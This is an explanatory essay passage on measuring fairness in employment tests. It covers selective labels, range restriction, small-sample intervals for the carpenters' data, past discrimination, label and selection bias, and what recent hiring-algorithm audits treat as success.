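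Teachers with difficult classes might also be less skilled, so Delgado and Sartain (2026), in *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings*, compared the same Chicago teachers in the same schools across different years. When a teacher's class was one standard deviation better in earlier achievement and behaviour, the teacher's rating rose by 0.07 standard deviations. Adjusting for this would raise black teachers' average rank by about 8 percentile points relative to other teachers. Evaluators may credit teachers for their pupils, or teachers may teach better in an easier class. Either way, a school that defined success by unadjusted ratings would partly be measuring which classes each teacher was assigned.

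The rating scale may also matter. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes an online platform for hiring workers that replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up or down. After the change, researchers no longer found racial gaps in customers' ratings or workers' incomes. This doesn't justify splitting ordinary ratings into good and poor, as the National Academies committee did with the carpenters, because the carpenters' supervisors had already rated them on a finer scale.

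### The applicants nobody rated

Even fair supervisors rate only the people they work with. Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels, because the employer's decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", it sees. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that Cole's measure is uninformative when an employer calculates it from its hires alone. Everyone in those records was selected, so the selection rate among successful people is 100% in every group, and the gap between groups is always zero.

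Missing performance ratings can even reverse the conclusion drawn from Thorndike's ratio. If the employer had ratings only for the carpenters who passed, it would count 69 passes for 60 good white carpenters, a ratio of 1.15, and 13 passes for 8 good black carpenters, a ratio of 1.63. The black group would seem to have too many places. When all the carpenters are included, the ratios are 0.97 for the white group and 0.81 for the black group, so the black group has too few.

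Testing current staff avoids this trap if some of them would fail the new test. But past hiring has usually screened out many of the people who would have scored low, which testing specialists call range restriction. Suppose two groups resemble those in Cole's Case B, differing by one standard deviation in scores and half a standard deviation in performance, and the test has a validity of .5. The employer once hired everyone who scored above the majority's average. It is now considering a cutoff one standard deviation higher and tries it out on its staff.

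| | Applicants: majority | Applicants: minority | Ratio | Staff: majority | Staff: minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate** | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 67% | 61% | 0.92 |
| **Selection rate** | 16% | 2% | 0.14 | 32% | 14% | 0.45 |
| **Chance for the successful** | 25% | 6% | 0.23 | 38% | 18% | 0.48 |

Nearly every figure for the staff is a misleading guide to applicants. The two groups of staff perform almost equally well because minority workers had to reach the same cutoff as majority workers to be hired. Among applicants who would succeed in the job, minority applicants have less than a quarter of the majority's chance of passing the new cutoff, but the staff data suggest they have almost half.

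Range restriction also makes a test look less valid. If u is the spread of scores among staff divided by the spread among applicants, the correlation among staff is

r(staff) = r × u / √(1 – r² + r²u²)

Hiring only the top half of a group reduces u to 0.60 and lowers a validity of .5 to .33. An employer that knows u can calculate the original validity if the regression line is straight and the scatter around it is even.

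Selecting people by test score distorts equal prediction less than the other standards, because it does not change the regression line. This holds only if the employer hired on the score alone. If managers also interviewed applicants, the low scorers they hired probably impressed them in some other way and will perform better than the low scorers they rejected.

#### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

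The most direct remedy is to hire some applicants regardless of their scores. Suppose 1,000 members of a group apply, 200 pass and 140 of those succeed on the job. The employer also hires a random 40 of the 800 who failed the test, and 12 of them succeed. At that rate, about 240 of the 800 would have succeeded, so an applicant capable of succeeding had a 140 in 380 chance of passing, or 37%. With only 40 people in the random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 49%. The method also has a downside for both the employer and the people hired, because 28 of the 40 failed at the job.

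A less costly version gives extra weight to candidates the employer knows little about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020; journal version 2026) built such an algorithm to choose whom to interview for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Their paper, *Hiring as Exploration*, reports that the algorithm increased the share of chosen candidates who were eventually hired. The researchers faced the same obstacle, because the company's records had no interview results for candidates the algorithm would have chosen but the company had not. They also measured quality by whether the company hired the person, not by how well the person later worked.

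An employer can instead predict how the rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions distort the estimated success rate of a whole group. If the employer rejects 70% of a group and a model overestimates the rejected applicants' success rate by ten points, the estimate for the whole group is seven points too high. To guarantee that the true gap between two groups' success rates is below ten points, the employer can keep both the measured gap and the difference between the two groups' distortions below five. Cole's measure needs a stricter version of this condition. The employer has to estimate the distortion from people it accepted earlier, so the method works badly for kinds of applicants it has almost never hired. In the researchers' partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a method with access to every outcome.

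Without a model, the employer can calculate bounds by assuming either that every rejected person would have failed on the job or that every one would have succeeded. If nobody had rated the carpenters who failed the test, good white carpenters' chance of passing would lie between 73% and 100%, and good black carpenters' chance between 20% and 100%. These bounds are valid but too wide to show which group had the higher chance.

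### Sixteen good carpenters

The carpenters' table has ratings for everyone, but Cole's comparison rests on only 16 good black carpenters. If they are a random sample of similar workers, Wilson's method, which suits small numbers, gives these 95% intervals:

| | Passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good white carpenters** | 60 of 71 | 85% | 74% to 91% |
| **Good black carpenters** | 8 of 16 | 50% | 28% to 72% |

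The difference of 35 percentage points has an interval of about 10 to 57 points. For the ratio of the two rates, the usual calculation takes the logarithm of 0.59 and adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(1/8 – 1/16 + 1/60 – 1/71) = 0.50

Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.98. The data therefore suggest that good black carpenters had a smaller chance of passing, but they don't establish that the ratio is below four-fifths. The plain impact ratio is 0.38, and its whole interval, 0.24 to 0.61, is well below four-fifths.

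This uncertainty arises because conditioning on success discards the 29 black carpenters with poor ratings. To estimate a rate near 50% to within ten points, an auditor needs about 96 successful people. At the black carpenters' success rate of 36%, the auditor would have to test and rate about 270 people from the group. Few employers have that many workers from a minority group in one job, and combining jobs can hide disparities, as it did in the pymetrics data.

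### Performance that discrimination has already lowered

Even with accurate ratings for thousands of people, conditioning on performance could hide an injustice if past discrimination reduced the performance itself. Suppose half of each group would do a job well if everyone had equal schooling, but worse schools have cut the minority's success rate to 30%. An employer with a perfect test selects 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority. As with any perfect test, Thorndike's ratio is 1 in both groups and equalised odds holds. Only the plain impact ratio, 0.6, reflects the 20 in every 100 minority applicants who have lost a job because of their schooling.

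The schools lowered performance, and lower performance led to fewer jobs. An auditor who compares only people who perform equally well will not see any of this effect. Conditioning on credentials can also hide it, but a credential may be irrelevant to the job, whereas the employer is paying for performance.

On that basis, the employer replies that it is responsible only for its own selection. It didn't run the schools, and hiring people who can't yet do the work won't give them the education they missed. American law largely supports this position because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, disparate-impact law prohibits only unjustified disparities.

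The reply is strong when the damage happened elsewhere but much weaker when the employer helped to cause the low performance. Duke Power could hardly have relied on black employees' lack of experience in departments that it had kept them out of. In Tennessee, where principals and their assistants carried out more than 90% of classroom observations, a school that gives black teachers harder classes and then rates them lower has contributed to the gap. The reply also addresses only an employer's obligations. A government that wants to know how many jobs a group still loses because of past discrimination needs the unconditional figure.

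#### Assuming a fair world

In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues approach these problems by imagining a fair world and asking how bias could have turned it into an employer's data. Under label bias, some people's recorded outcomes are wrong, with a probability that depends only on their group and true outcome. Under selection bias, some people are missing from the data, with a probability that depends on the same two things.

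Each process leaves a recognisable pattern. If supervisors mark down a fifth of the minority's successes, the minority's recorded success rate is 80% of its true rate at every level of qualification. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, 0% of men with a bachelor's degree, 75% with a master's and 100% with a doctorate have a favourable outcome, compared with 0%, 50% and 67% of women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's at every level. This would happen if equally qualified men and women had the same true rate and someone had recorded a third of the women's successes as failures. But a real difference in outcomes could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the records were biased.

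They also show that a repaired model may still look unfair when it is tested on biased data. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 50 well-qualified members, with an 80% chance of success, and 50 less-qualified members, with a 20% chance, so that half of each group would succeed. If half of the minority's successes are missing from the data, the remaining 75 people include too few well-qualified members. A model that predicts the correct chances of 80% and 20% will then average 50% for the majority and 44% for the minority. An auditor who required equal averages on this data set would reject the correct model.

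Different biases can produce identical data, so Favier and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine the right cutoffs from the data without further assumptions. One could assume that both groups have the same success rate in the fair world, or that people with the same qualifications have the same chance of success whatever their group. The first assumption implies that every difference in recorded success rates is bias, while the second allows differences due to unequal qualifications. Choosing between them raises the dispute over past discrimination again. The researchers' model of label bias also leaves out a difficult case from the start of this section, in which supervisors mark down mainly the good workers with low test scores.

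#### What recent audits count as success

Much recent research on hiring algorithms has no measure of job performance. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tests a method for detecting when a person's sex, race or age changed an individual decision. The data come from the US census, not from job applications, and the "true label" is an income above $50,000, which Barach treats as the decision to advance a candidate. Barach trained a model on the same data to stand in for an employer's software, audited it, and ran a second test on COMPAS data about defendants.

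The method re-scores each person after replacing their protected characteristics with those of the favoured group. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of the people who would otherwise have advanced. The method helps show how a model uses sex or race. But 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data earned more than $50,000, and unequal pay for the same work could explain part of that difference. Applying Cole's rule to these data would equalise the chances of high earners rather than those of good workers.

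In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023) used data from 2,501 real job applicants, but their models learned to predict the employer's screening decisions rather than job performance. The employer had passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. "Successful" here means that the employer passed the applicant. If that screening was unfair, a model could still satisfy Cole's rule by giving equal chances to applicants from each group who had passed it.
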